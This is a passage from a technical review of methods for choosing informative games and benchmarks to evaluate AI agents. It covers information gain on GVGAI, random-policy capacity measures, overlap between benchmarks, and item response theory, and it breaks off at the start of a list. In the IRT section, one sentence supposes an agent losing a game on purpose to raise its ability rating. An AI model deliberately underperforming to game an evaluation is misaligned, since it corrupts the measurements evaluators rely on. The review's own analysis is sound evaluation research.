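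Wins and losses fit the Gaussian assumption badly, because a single play scores either 1 or 0. The paper's example of a game that separates two agents well has win rates of 0.1 and 0.9. Both agents have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the formula gives a gain of only 0.13 bits. The exact mutual information, calculated as in the earlier coin-like examples, is 0.53 bits. With a third agent that wins half the time, the formula gives 0.06 bits and the exact answer is 0.35. The confusion matrix for those three agents is also odd. A result of 0.5 points to the agent that averages 0.5 with probability 0.31, but to each of the other two with probability 0.34, because the bell curve for the 0.5 agent is wider and therefore lower.

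The formula can also give too high a value. One win or loss cannot supply more than 1 bit, yet six games have published win-rate gains above that. If nine agents always lose a game, nine always win it and nine win half the time, the true information gain is 0.667 bits per play. The formula gives about 1.06, largely because it treats a result of exactly 0 or 1 as ruling out the nine erratic agents, although every one of their plays ends in a 0 or a 1.

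When the formula compares an agent that has no noise with itself, σ₁ + σ₂ is zero and the weight is undefined. This is common in GVGAI, where many agents win a given game every time or never. The paper does not explain how the program handles this case, but the results for Invest are consistent with replacing zero with a small constant. In that game, every agent has a win rate of 0 with no noise, and the combined gain equals the gain on score to eight decimal places.

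Using a constant in place of zero avoids the division by zero but can make nearly tied agents look easy to tell apart. Suppose one agent never wins in 1,369 plays and another wins once. They are practically tied, and the exact mutual information is 0.0004 bits. With a very small constant, the formula gives 0.54 bits. The bell curve for the agent that never wins becomes a tall spike at 0, so a result of 0 seems to identify that agent with near certainty. A result of 0.0007, the other agent's average, then points to the wrong agent with a probability of two thirds. A larger constant would give a different answer, so anyone who reuses the measure should report the constant and try several values.

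Part of that 0.54 comes from using log₂ n as the starting value. Mutual information should start from the entropy of the matrix's column averages, which equals log₂ n only if those averages are all equal. In this example the first agent's column averages 5/6, so the starting value should be 0.65 bits rather than 1, and the gain falls to 0.19. In the three-agent table the column averages are almost equal, so the correction is negligible.

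There is little reason to use the Gaussian formula for win rates. The plays give each agent's chance of winning, and the exact mutual information can be calculated from those chances even when the variance is zero. For scores, a histogram of individual plays could replace the Gaussian formula if each agent has enough plays to fill it. The Gaussian formula is convenient when a published table contains only the two numbers it needs for each agent and game.

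Starting with equal probabilities is reasonable for an observer who has no idea which agent is playing, but it gives families of similar agents extra influence. If five of 27 agents are near-copies, a game that only separates these five from the rest yields 0.69 bits of information. If four of the five are removed, leaving 23 agents, the same game yields 0.26 bits. Anderson's account suggests that the team guarded against this by leaving out variants of the same agent.

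### A different pool gives a different answer

The main objection to information gain is that it depends on the agent pool as well as the game. In the game where three agents average 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gain is 0.91 bits. If three better agents later average 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 with the same noise, the gain falls to about 0.001 bits, even though the game is unchanged.

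Sister Saviour, another of the deceptive games, shows the opposite change. The agent can kill three hostages for 2 points each or rescue them for 1 point each, but only an agent that has rescued all three is strong enough to defeat the enemy for 17 points. In Anderson's later experiments, only ensembles, which combine the advice of several algorithms at every move, won the game. Without them, the win rates would have given 0 bits of information about which agent was playing, and a researcher might have dropped the game as hopeless.

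Stephenson and colleagues accept the point and describe their results as a product of the "combined game-agent ecosystem". They expect that games that are now too hard could become more informative with other agents, and say that the list of best games may well change. They see the method as the lasting contribution. It suits an organiser who wants to separate this year's entrants and can recalculate next year. It helps less with a new kind of agent, since a game that separates 27 known planners may not separate the newcomer from the best of them. Recalculating also requires a full score table, which means testing every agent on every game, and picking informative games was meant to avoid that work. The published gains describe planners entered in GVGAI contests up to 2018, and it would be unwise to apply them to learned policies or language models without new data.

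### Replacing the agents with random policies

One way around the agent pool is to use policies that nobody has trained. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, fill neural networks with random weights, let each network act, and measure how much the total reward reveals about which network was acting. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between the reward R of one episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, and the network's weights θ:

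PIC = H(R) − average over θ of H(R | θ)

H(R) is the entropy of the rewards from all the networks together, and H(R | θ) is the entropy of the rewards from one network. PIC is high when different networks get different rewards and each network's rewards are consistent. It has the same form as information gain, with random networks in place of the agents.

To estimate information gain, Furuta and colleagues draw N sets of network weights, run each network for M episodes without training, and sort the rewards into equal-width bins between the lowest and the highest. They calculate the entropy of all the rewards and subtract the average entropy of a single network's rewards. They bin the reward from each episode rather than each network's average, so the calculation includes the noise between episodes.

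Furuta and colleagues first tested PIC on a tiny artificial task with the reward one, two or three moves from the start. As the distance grew, PIC fell from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.050 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the random networks' average reward fell from 0.45 to 0.25 to 0.11.

The main experiment covered 13 standard control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of weights for each of 56 combinations of network design and starting distribution, and ran each of the 56,000 resulting networks for 1,000 episodes. They compared the results with the average score of 10 to 23 trained agents per task, on a scale from the worst random result to the best result of any kind. PIC did not correlate significantly with the trained agents' scores (−0.30). The plain variance of the rewards did slightly better (0.37).

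A possible reason is that PIC increases with differences of any kind, including differences between terrible policies. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, random networks vary widely in their rewards and PIC is high at 3.57 nats, but almost none of the networks comes close to performing well. The estimate also depends on the number of episodes. With 1,000 episodes per network, the entropy for one network cannot exceed ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, whereas the entropy of all the rewards in 100,000 bins can reach 11.51. On Pendulum the two estimates are 6.81 and 10.52, giving a PIC of 3.71. The first is so close to its limit that most episodes must have landed in bins of their own, so more episodes would probably raise it and lower the PIC.

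Furuta and colleagues therefore prefer a variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC). It replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable, which is "optimal" with probability:

p(optimal) = exp((r − r_max) / η)

Here r is the episode's reward, r_max is the highest possible reward, and η sets how quickly the probability drops as the reward falls below r_max. If η is 10, an episode 10 points short of the maximum has a 37% chance of counting as optimal, and one 50 points short has less than a 1% chance. POIC is the mutual information between whether an episode counts as optimal and the policy's weights, calculated with the η that makes it largest. Differences among very bad policies hardly affect POIC, and calculating it doesn't require sorting rewards into bins.

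The correlation between POIC and the trained agents' performance was 0.81, and it was still 0.78 after the researchers removed the three tasks with the highest POIC. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks, but the alternatives, including the number of possible actions and episode length, all had much weaker correlations.

Both measures also helped to compare versions of the same task. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to touch a target, and one family of reward functions subtracts a point for every step spent outside a given radius. When the radius grew from 0.01 to 0.15, PIC rose from 0.024 to 0.561 and POIC from 0.000009 to 0.033. The normalised score of PPO, a common learning algorithm, rose from 0.009 to 0.586. In both Reacher and a maze task, each tested with 16 reward functions, the two measures had significant positive correlations with PPO's results. However,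 the maze figures appear to contain a copying error, because the published PIC and normalised score are identical to three decimals for all four radius-type reward functions.

Both measures still depend on a pool of agents, in a sense, because the random networks are one. Furuta and colleagues consider the biggest limitation to be that the results depend on the distribution of weights. They compared seven network designs, with different ways of setting the initial weights, on one task at a time. The correlation between PIC and learning success ranged from 0.94 on the pole-balancing task to −0.97 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Both measures also describe the start of learning and may miss obstacles that appear later. The researchers left larger networks and Atari games with screen images to future work.

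What the random networks reveal is closer to ease of learning than to discrimination. A learner that tries variations of its policy has to work out which variation is better, and this is easier when rewards differ clearly. For two policies with Gaussian rewards, Furuta and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of preferring the worse one after N episodes of each:

chance of error ≤ exp(−(N/2) × (gap / (σ₁ + σ₂))²)

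If the policies are equally noisy and their averages are one standard deviation apart, 24 episodes of each keep the chance of error below 5%. Adding their standard deviations overstates the noise, but this only makes the limit more cautious.

A task that is easy to learn may be useless for comparing agents that have learned it. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, has the highest POIC of the 13, at 0.153 nats, but 17 of the 23 trained versions reached its ceiling of 200 points. Humanoid has the lowest, at 0.00005, yet trained agents' scores on it range from 81 to 8,264. Random networks would also score 0 on a game like Cavern in the invented table, where random play scores 0, so both capacities would be 0. They would stay at 0 even if someone built two agents that could explore the caverns, one much better than the other.

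## Overlap between games and the diversity of a suite

Information gain measures each game separately, so the ten games with the highest gains could all separate the same agents in the same way. Two games are redundant to the extent that they give the same information about the agents. A suite is diverse if its games separate the agents in different ways.

### Correlations between games

The simplest test of whether two games are redundant is to correlate their columns in the score table. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the average scores on two games rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks. In the invented table, Maze and Duel have a Pearson correlation of 0.33 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5, while Maze and Shooter have −0.86 and −0.5.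 Cavern's correlation with every other game is undefined, because its scores don't vary and the formula would divide by zero.

Stephenson and colleagues correlated every pair of the 108 GVGAI games across their 27 agents, once using win rates and once using scores. They then grouped the games by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every game in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

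Most games' win rates correlated only weakly with each other. The exceptions were three clusters, mostly of puzzle games such as Sokoban and Zenpuzzle, which probably correlate because they all require long-term planning. Another cluster, which correlated slightly negatively with the rest of the collection, contained very hard games, such as Plants, and games that nobody can win, such as Invest. Invest's place there is doubtful because its correlations, like Cavern's, are undefined.

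Most games were alike when compared by score. GVGAI designers usually award points for progress, so agents that get further score more on almost any game. Three clusters of games that award points only near the end had strong negative correlations with the rest. Stephenson and colleagues also describe each of these clusters as strongly opposed to the other two, but that can't be true of all of them, because the average correlation among four groups (the three clusters and the remaining games) can't be below −1/3.

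*Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018) describes an earlier clustering of GVGAI games based on win rates and game features. The clustering produced three small groups and one very large one, which is not much help in choosing a varied suite.

Weak correlations are also hard to interpret with so few agents. If two games were unrelated, their correlation across 27 agents would still fall outside ±0.38 about one time in twenty. The 108 games form 5,778 pairs, so about 290 pairs would fall outside that range by chance even if all the games were unrelated.

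Noise makes games look less alike than they are. If two games measure the same thing, but each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between them is only 0.5. Play-to-play noise matters little in the GVGAI table, where each average covers 1,369 plays, but it matters a lot in small tests of language models. When *lmgame-Bench* (2025) added Super Mario Bros. to its comparison of games and other benchmarks, the game's rankings agreed less with the rest. The paper gives high variance and difficulties with vision as likely reasons.

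A single number can summarise a whole table of correlations. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use effective dimensionality (ED), which estimates how many independent directions the agents differ in. If k games all have the same spread and every pair has the correlation r, the formula reduces to:

ED = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r²)

Ten uncorrelated games have an ED of 10. The ED falls to 3.1 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.2 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, had an ED of only 1.7 across 4,576 models.

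Noise inflates this number. Ten copies of one game, each with a reliability of 0.5, would also have an ED of 3.1. For similar reasons, Sha and Zhao treat ED as an upper bound. Their most diverse benchmark, the programming test BigCodeBench, had an ED of 29. But only eight of its dimensions stood out from shuffled data, and only two or three were reasonably stable when Sha and Zhao split the models into halves.

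### Joint information gain and the ten-game set

An organiser can't tell from the clusters alone which game to take from each, and the correlations use only one measure of performance at a time. Stephenson and colleagues therefore extended information gain to sets of games. An agent's weight for a set is the product of its weights on the individual games. The rest of the calculation is the same as for one game, and the maximum is still 4.75 bits.

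There are about 39 trillion ways to choose ten games from 108, so the selection uses a greedy procedure. It starts with the game that has the highest gain, then repeatedly adds whichever game raises the joint gain most, which takes only 1,035 calculations. The last column below converts the remaining uncertainty into a number of equally likely agents.

| Game added | Bits added | Total bits | Agents left |
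|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1.89 | 1.89 | 7.3 |
| Invest | 1.19 | 3.08 | 3.2 |
| Labyrinthdual | 0.74 | 3.82 | 1.9 |
| Tercio | 0.41 | 4.23 | 1.4 |
| Sister Saviour | 0.18 | 4.41 | 1.3 |
| Avoidgeorge | 0.13 | 4.54 | 1.2 |
| Escape | 0.06 | 4.60 | 1.1 |
| Whackamole | 0.04 | 4.64 | 1.1 |
| Chopper | 0.03 | 4.67 | 1.1 |
| Watergame | 0.01 | 4.68 | 1.0 |

Three games provide 80% of the maximum and four provide 89%. Only five of the ten games are also among the ten with the highest individual gains. Intersection, which ranks third on its own with 1.59 bits, is missing. Stephenson and colleagues think it probably gives the same information as Freeway, since the two games have similar gameplay and are close together in the correlation matrices. Chopper ranks fourth on its own but was chosen ninth, when it could add little new information.

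The early choices are more meaningful than the late ones. Freeway, Invest and Labyrinthdual each add at least 0.7 bits, whereas the last four games together add less than 0.15, so small errors in the formula could easily change the order in which those four are chosen. The double counting of win rate and score also affects this table, so Tercio's information is in effect counted twice.

### What happens when a game is copied

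A good measure of diversity should give little credit to an exact copy of a game already in the suite. The three-agent example from the previous section provides a test. The agents average 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the copy has the same averages and noise but is played separately, so its random errors are new. Applying the joint formula by hand gives these gains, in bits:

| Games | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
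|---|---|---|
| One game | 0.91 | 0.021 |
| The game and an exact copy | 1.41 | 0.073 |
| The game and one with a different order | 1.50 | 0.053 |

In the last row, the second game swaps the averages of the weakest and middle agents. With low noise, the copy adds 0.50 bits and the different game adds 0.59, so a copy would have provided most of the different game's gain. A copy adds information because it gives the observer a second look. An agent 0.4 away from the right one has a relative weight of 0.135 after one game and 0.135², or 0.018, after two.

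Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, make the same point about measurements in general. A second measurement with the same average as the first still adds information if its noise is independent, but adds nothing if its noise is also identical.

So the joint gain mixes diversity with repeated measurement. Exact mutual information does too, which is appropriate if the aim is to identify an agent from a single play of each game. A suite designer has a different aim, because replaying the first game gives a second measurement with less work than building and maintaining another game.

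A more serious fault appears in the noisy column, where the copy gets a higher rating than the game with a different order, so a greedy search would choose the copy. Exact mutual information ranks them correctly, with about 0.60 bits for the game and its copy and about 0.7 bits for the two different games.

The same column contradicts Stephenson and colleagues' claim that the gain from two games is "always less than or equal to the sum" of their separate gains. The claim holds for true mutual information when the noise in the two games is independent. In this example, the true value is about 0.37 bits for one copy of the noisy game and 0.60 for two. But the approximate formula gives 0.021 bits for one copy and 0.073 for two, more than three times as much. When agents are hard to tell apart, the formula's gain grows roughly with the square of the evidence, so doubling the evidence nearly quadruples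 the gain.

Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that true information gain has diminishing returns when the observations are independent once the target (here, the agent's identity) is known, so a greedy choice of ten observations achieves at least 65% of the best possible gain. That guarantee doesn't cover the greedy procedure here, because the approximate formula doesn't always have diminishing returns. This hardly matters for the ten GVGAI games, because their total is already 98.5% of the maximum and no other ten could do much better by the same formula. A better combination than the first two or three games could exist, though.

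It is unclear how strongly copying affects the actual GVGAI choices. The omission of Intersection suggests that the procedure penalises at least some overlap. Stephenson and colleagues published their data and code, so one could test this directly by entering Freeway twice and seeing how soon the procedure picks the second copy.

A copy of a game is easier to recognise when agents are tied. Suppose one agent averages 0.1 on a game and the other two average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The information gain is 0.91 bits. Adding a copy of the game raises the gain only to 0.92 bits, because extra plays do not help distinguish the tied agents. Adding a game on which one of the tied agents does badly and the other two agents do well raises it to 1.58 bits, almost the maximum. Comparing the gain from each candidate game with the gain from extra plays of the games already chosen would therefore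 show whether the candidate adds new information or only reduces noise.

### Choosing by spread and overlap

Another approach rates spread and overlap separately. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, studied 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging distances and pointing to objects. They also chose benchmarks greedily, rating each candidate by:

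utility = Gini coefficient × (1 − R²)

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the models' scores are. R² is the share of the variation in those scores that a linear formula can reproduce from the benchmarks already chosen. Because the rating multiplies the two parts, a benchmark needs both spread and new information to rate highly.

The procedure first picked RefSpatial-Bench, a pointing test, and then passed over another pointing test, Where2Place, three times. Where2Place had the second-highest Gini coefficient of the twelve benchmarks, but its rankings had a correlation of 0.86 with RefSpatial-Bench's. Four benchmarks provided 78.5% of the total utility. The first pick depends on the measure of spread. The Gini coefficient, like the Discriminability Score, favours tests with low average scores. Where2Place has a larger standard deviation than RefSpatial-Bench (19.8 points against 18.1),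 so the procedure would have picked it first using that measure.

This method detects copied games well if the averages are precise. With 1,369 plays per agent, a copy of either three-agent game would have an R² close to 1 and a utility close to 0. With one play per agent, the copy would keep about 16% of its original utility in the low-noise game and 84% in the noisy one, because the formula counts unexplained noise as new information. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a benchmark may be hard to predict only because it is noisy.

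Choosing games by low correlation alone is even riskier, because a game with random results doesn't correlate with anything. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applied this rule to 54 benchmarks for language models and agents, at each step adding the benchmark whose highest correlation with any already chosen was lowest. It added only 12 before every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. This is good evidence that the other 42 overlap with the chosen 12, but it doesn't show that all 12 are informative.

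### Games that look different

Game designers usually use "diversity" differently, to mean that games differ in their maps, rules or appearance. *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 184 papers on measuring it. Some methods compare content, such as the tiles in two levels. Hamming distance counts the positions where the tiles differ, while edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If a designer shifts a row of tiles one place to the right, the Hamming distance may be large, but the edit distance is at most two. Other methods compare what players do, such as their recorded sequences of actions. Li and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures every kind of diversity.

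The choice of distance measure can reverse which of two pairs of games is more alike. *Measuring Board Game Distance* (Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues, 2023) described 1,059 board games by 499 properties of their rules, equipment and typical play. Cosine distance, which compares the proportions of the property values, puts Magic Square and Rock-Paper-Scissors much further apart (0.44) than the chess-like games Tenjiku Shogi and Chex (0.14). Euclidean distance, which also takes account of the size of those values, puts the first pair closer together than the second (0.30 against 0.38).

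None of these methods uses the agents' results, so they measure something different from the diversity of a suite. Two mazes may look nothing alike yet rank every agent in the same order, while a small rule change might defeat one type of agent and leave the others unaffected.

The GVGAI games allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of diversity. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) had a language model summarise the rules of 80 GVGAI games, grouped the summaries by meaning into nine clusters, and took the most typical game from each. None of their nine games is in the ten-game set. Seven of the ten games were among the 80, and four of those seven (Freeway, Labyrinthdual, Avoidgeorge and Escape) are in the same cluster, along with Intersection. So Freeway is similar in content to Intersection, which apparently repeats Freeway's information,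 but also to Labyrinthdual, which added 0.74 bits. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cluster contains a quarter of the 80 games and, as Jiwatode and colleagues note, text summaries may miss details of how a game works.

Sha and Zhao ran a more controlled test on BigCodeBench, using the results of 153 models. A hundred tasks that all used the pandas software library had an ED of about 18, and a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries had an ED of about 19, so varying the subject matter made almost no difference. When they chose the hundred tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures, the ED fell to about 10. A function-calling benchmark with 20 categories had an ED of just 1.5. Its categories for simple Python, Java and JavaScript tasks separated the models in much the same way.

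*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in language models, provides similar evidence from games. It measured how far each of its games was from two well-known simplified forms of poker. Once it controlled for five general properties of the games, that distance did not predict how closely a game's ranking matched the overall ranking.

The content of the games still matters when designers want a suite to cover particular skills. For *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a suite of games for language models, 15 AI researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of six abilities. Ratings like these can reveal a skill that no game in the suite requires, but agents' scores are needed to tell whether the games separate agents on the rated skills.

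### Shared rankings and shared abilities

Similar rankings on two games are not enough to conclude that the games require the same ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the ability or safety property it was meant to measure. If the labels were accurate, benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly, with less agreement between benchmarks with different labels. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

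Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed on model rankings about as closely as those with the same label. For example, the rankings did not distinguish tests of knowledge from tests of reasoning. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. As expected, models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that sound harmful.

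The correlation between two benchmarks sometimes depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Desai and colleagues predicted this correlation from whether the benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. The GVGAI correlations by score may partly reflect a similar effect, since the games in the clusters that stood out awarded their points late. Two games could require the same skill but fall into different clusters because one rewards progress and the other only completion.

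Correlations are more useful for raising doubts about a particular test. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its average with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The correlations don't explain this difference, but the content of the questions suggests a reason. In one question, John and Maria often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

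High correlations may also reflect general ability. A strong agent tends to do well at everything, so even two games with no special skill in common will rank a mixed pool of agents similarly. Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect and say that future work could. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated it using nine general benchmarks on the same models. When they removed general ability, the average correlation between their 12 benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250, so about half of the apparent overlap came from some models being better all round.

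The choice of agents can also create or hide overlap. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found very high correlations between benchmarks on unrelated subjects when only leading models had scores on both, and attributed them to the sample of models. In Sha and Zhao's data, the correlation between MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models but −0.64 among 188 selected models. A designer would conclude from the full pool alone that the two tests partly overlap, and from the selected models alone that they reward opposite strengths.

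## Item response theory: whether a game favours the stronger agents

A game's variance and information gain would stay the same if its best and worst agents swapped scores, so neither measure shows whether stronger agents succeed more often on that game. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to analyse exams, estimates this by treating each agent as a test-taker and each game as an exam question. "Stronger" here means doing well on the rest of the suite, because the score table contains no other evidence of strength.

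### The two-parameter model

The usual version of IRT calculates an agent's chance of succeeding at a game as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Each agent has a single ability score. Each game has a difficulty and an IRT discrimination, a. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a determines how quickly the chance of success changes with ability around that point. If the difficulty is 0 and a is 2, agents with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 succeed 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. If a is close to 0, strong and weak agents succeed about equally often. If a is −2, weaker agents succeed more often, and the same four agents succeed 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% of the time.

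Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Its direction is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and IRT discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts pick the direction that gives most games a positive IRT discrimination. A negative value therefore means that a game tends to favour agents that do worse on most of the suite. If most games in a suite favoured the weaker agents, the games that favoured the stronger ones would have negative values.

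Neither the agents' abilities nor the games' parameters are known in advance, so the standard procedure estimates both from the same table of successes and failures, alternating between them. It starts with rough ability estimates, such as the number of games each agent passed, and finds the difficulty and IRT discrimination that make each game's results most probable. It then uses those values to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

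*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) explains that treating every ability as a separate unknown keeps the estimates for the games from converging on the true values. Adding agents doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown. Many programs therefore assume that abilities follow a bell curve and average over it while estimating the games' parameters.

When every agent plays every game, an agent's estimated ability depends only on the sum of the IRT discriminations of the games it passed. Passing a game with an IRT discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as passing one with 0.5, and passing a game with a negative IRT discrimination lowers the estimate. Passing a hard game counts no more than passing an easy one with the same IRT discrimination.

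A game's Fisher information measures how precisely one result locates an agent's ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the formula as:

Fisher information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's probability of success. If a is 2 and the agent's ability equals the difficulty, p is 0.5 and the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1. For an agent two units above the difficulty, p is 0.982 and the information is only 0.07, so you would need about 14 such games to learn as much about this agent as you would from one game with the first. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) therefore matches each task to the ability of the coding agent under test.

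### A game that weak agents win

Fisher information contains the square of a, so it ignores direction just as information gain does. Two invented games show what this means in practice. Both have a difficulty of 0, but Ladder has an IRT discrimination of 6 and Trap has one of −6. Four agents win them at these rates:

| Ability | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0% | 5% | 95% | 100% |
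| Trap | 100% | 95% | 5% | 0% |

One play of either game provides 0.86 bits of information about which agent is playing, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a win-or-loss result. By this measure, the two games identify the agent equally well. But they are opposites in IRT discrimination, which measures whether the agents that succeed at a game also succeed at other games.

An organiser who ranks agents by average win rate needs both answers. All four agents average 50% over Ladder and Trap, so adding Trap to the suite removes the ranking that Ladder alone would give. An organiser who estimates abilities with IRT could keep Trap, because a win on it counts as evidence of weakness. But an agent could then improve its rating by losing at Trap on purpose.

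### Atari and GVGAI games under the model

The main application of IRT to game suites is *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018). They collected published results for about 40 learned agents on 49 Atari games from about a dozen papers. They left out agents that look ahead with a simulator, since human players have no such help. They also removed near-duplicate results (correlation above 0.99), but many DQN variants remained.

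For GVGAI, they used the 23 agents entered in the 2015 competition. Each agent had played five levels of each of 49 games, five times per level, for a total of 28,175 plays. They analysed each level separately.

The two-parameter model requires each result to be classed as a success or a failure. On Atari, an agent succeeded if it scored at least as much as the human reference player. On GVGAI, it succeeded if it won at least as often as it lost, or at least three plays out of five.

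The model can't be fitted to a game on which every agent gets the same result. On Atari, this ruled out eight games. No agent reached the human score on Alien, Asteroids, Bowling, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man or Private Eye, and every agent reached it on Krull. On GVGAI, 91 of a possible 245 levels were dropped, leaving 154. The eleven games that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo name as affected have only 55 levels in total, so the two researchers apparently dropped other levels without saying why.

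IRT discrimination was positive for 37 of the 41 remaining Atari games and 148 of the 154 GVGAI levels, so most games in both suites favour the agents that do well overall. This is reassuring, but it partly follows from the method, because overall performance is calculated from the same games.

The negative values on GVGAI were all close to 0, from −0.05 to −0.19. The table below lists those on Atari, taken from *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), the journal version of the study. The last two columns show the results of the model's formula for a very weak and a very strong agent.

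| Game | IRT discrimination | Difficulty | Success at ability −3 | Success at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | −0.64 | −5.16 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Centipede | −0.41 | −6.50 | 19% | 2% |
| Video Pinball | −0.29 | 2.54 | 83% | 47% |
| Tennis | −0.13 | 8.22 | 81% | 66% |

Most agents pass Tennis, although Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe it as having the highest difficulty of all the Atari games. When *a* is negative, the difficulty scale is reversed, so a high value means an easy game. Venture, with a difficulty of −5.16, is hard.

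Their explanation for Tennis draws on a remark by Bellemare and colleagues. Winning points at Tennis takes fairly elaborate play, but an agent can avoid losing points by never serving. The usual human reference score is about −9, so an agent that never serves and stays at 0 counts as better than human, while one that serves to try to win points and loses may count as a failure. If this is what happened, the problem is the definition of success, and a threshold above 0 would fix it.

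Faulty scoring is also the main cause of such reversals in question-and-answer benchmarks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models and flagged questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In games, which have no answer key, a badly placed pass mark can cause the same kind of reversal.

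The negative value for Tennis may also be due to chance. If m agents have known abilities with a standard deviation of 1, and an average agent succeeds with probability p, the standard error of a game's IRT discrimination is roughly 1/√(m × p × (1 − p)). For Tennis, m is about 40 and p is 0.74, so the standard error is 0.36, nearly three times the size of the estimate. By the same calculation, all ten negative values lie within one standard error of 0. The value for Venture depends on one or two agents because hardly any passed.

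### Few agents and very steep curves

The largest positive values are even less reliable. Asterix has an IRT discrimination of 58, Frostbite has 53, and one level of the GVGAI game Wait for Breakfast has 123. By comparison, when Bulut fitted the model to 166 runs of coding agents on 473 programming tasks, the median was 2.3.

With a discrimination value of 58, the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over 0.075 units of ability. Forty agents spread evenly over six units would be about 0.15 units apart, twice that distance. A curve this steep almost certainly means that every agent above some ability passed and every agent below it failed. A higher value would then always fit the results better, so the estimate never converges, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out. The published values of 58 and 123 probably reflect where the program stopped, so there is no reason to think that Wait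 for Breakfast separates agents better than Asterix does.

A steep curve is also useful only for agents whose ability is close to the game's difficulty. For Asterix, the Fisher information formula gives about 850 for an agent exactly at that difficulty, but only 0.03 for an agent 0.2 units away.

At the other extreme, one level of Catapults and one level of Ice and Fire each have a difficulty of 84.53, on a scale where agents range from about −3 to 3. Both levels have an IRT discrimination of 0.04, which is consistent with only one of the 23 agents succeeding. The difficulty is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the discrimination, which is close to 0. But Ice and Fire ranked fifth of 108 games for information gain from win rates in the study by Stephenson and colleagues, who used a different pool of agents and many more plays.

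Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well high discrimination estimates hold up, using safety tests of 192 language models. They split the models in half and picked the 25 test items with the highest IRT discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark of harmful requests and 38% on another. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

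The GVGAI analysis had 23 agents, and Bulut cites a warning that even 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) got useful results from 29 language models, but only by comparing each statistic with simulated data of the same size. The problem largely disappears with 1,000 models, at least for difficulty. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, difficulty estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992.

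Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo checked their fits. They recommend rerunning the program from different starting values, and they found no inconsistent results and no games the model fitted badly. But rerunning the program only tests whether it reaches the same answer from the same table. It can't show whether another 23 agents would have given similar values.

Reducing scores to passes and failures also discards much of the information in them. In the invented table at the start, agents A, B and C score 70%, 40% and 60% of human performance on Duel, so all three fail and Duel drops out of the analysis. On Shooter they score 80%, 60% and 900%, and A and B become identical. Whether DQN passes Beam Rider depends on which human reference score the researcher uses.

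Researchers can avoid the cut in several ways:

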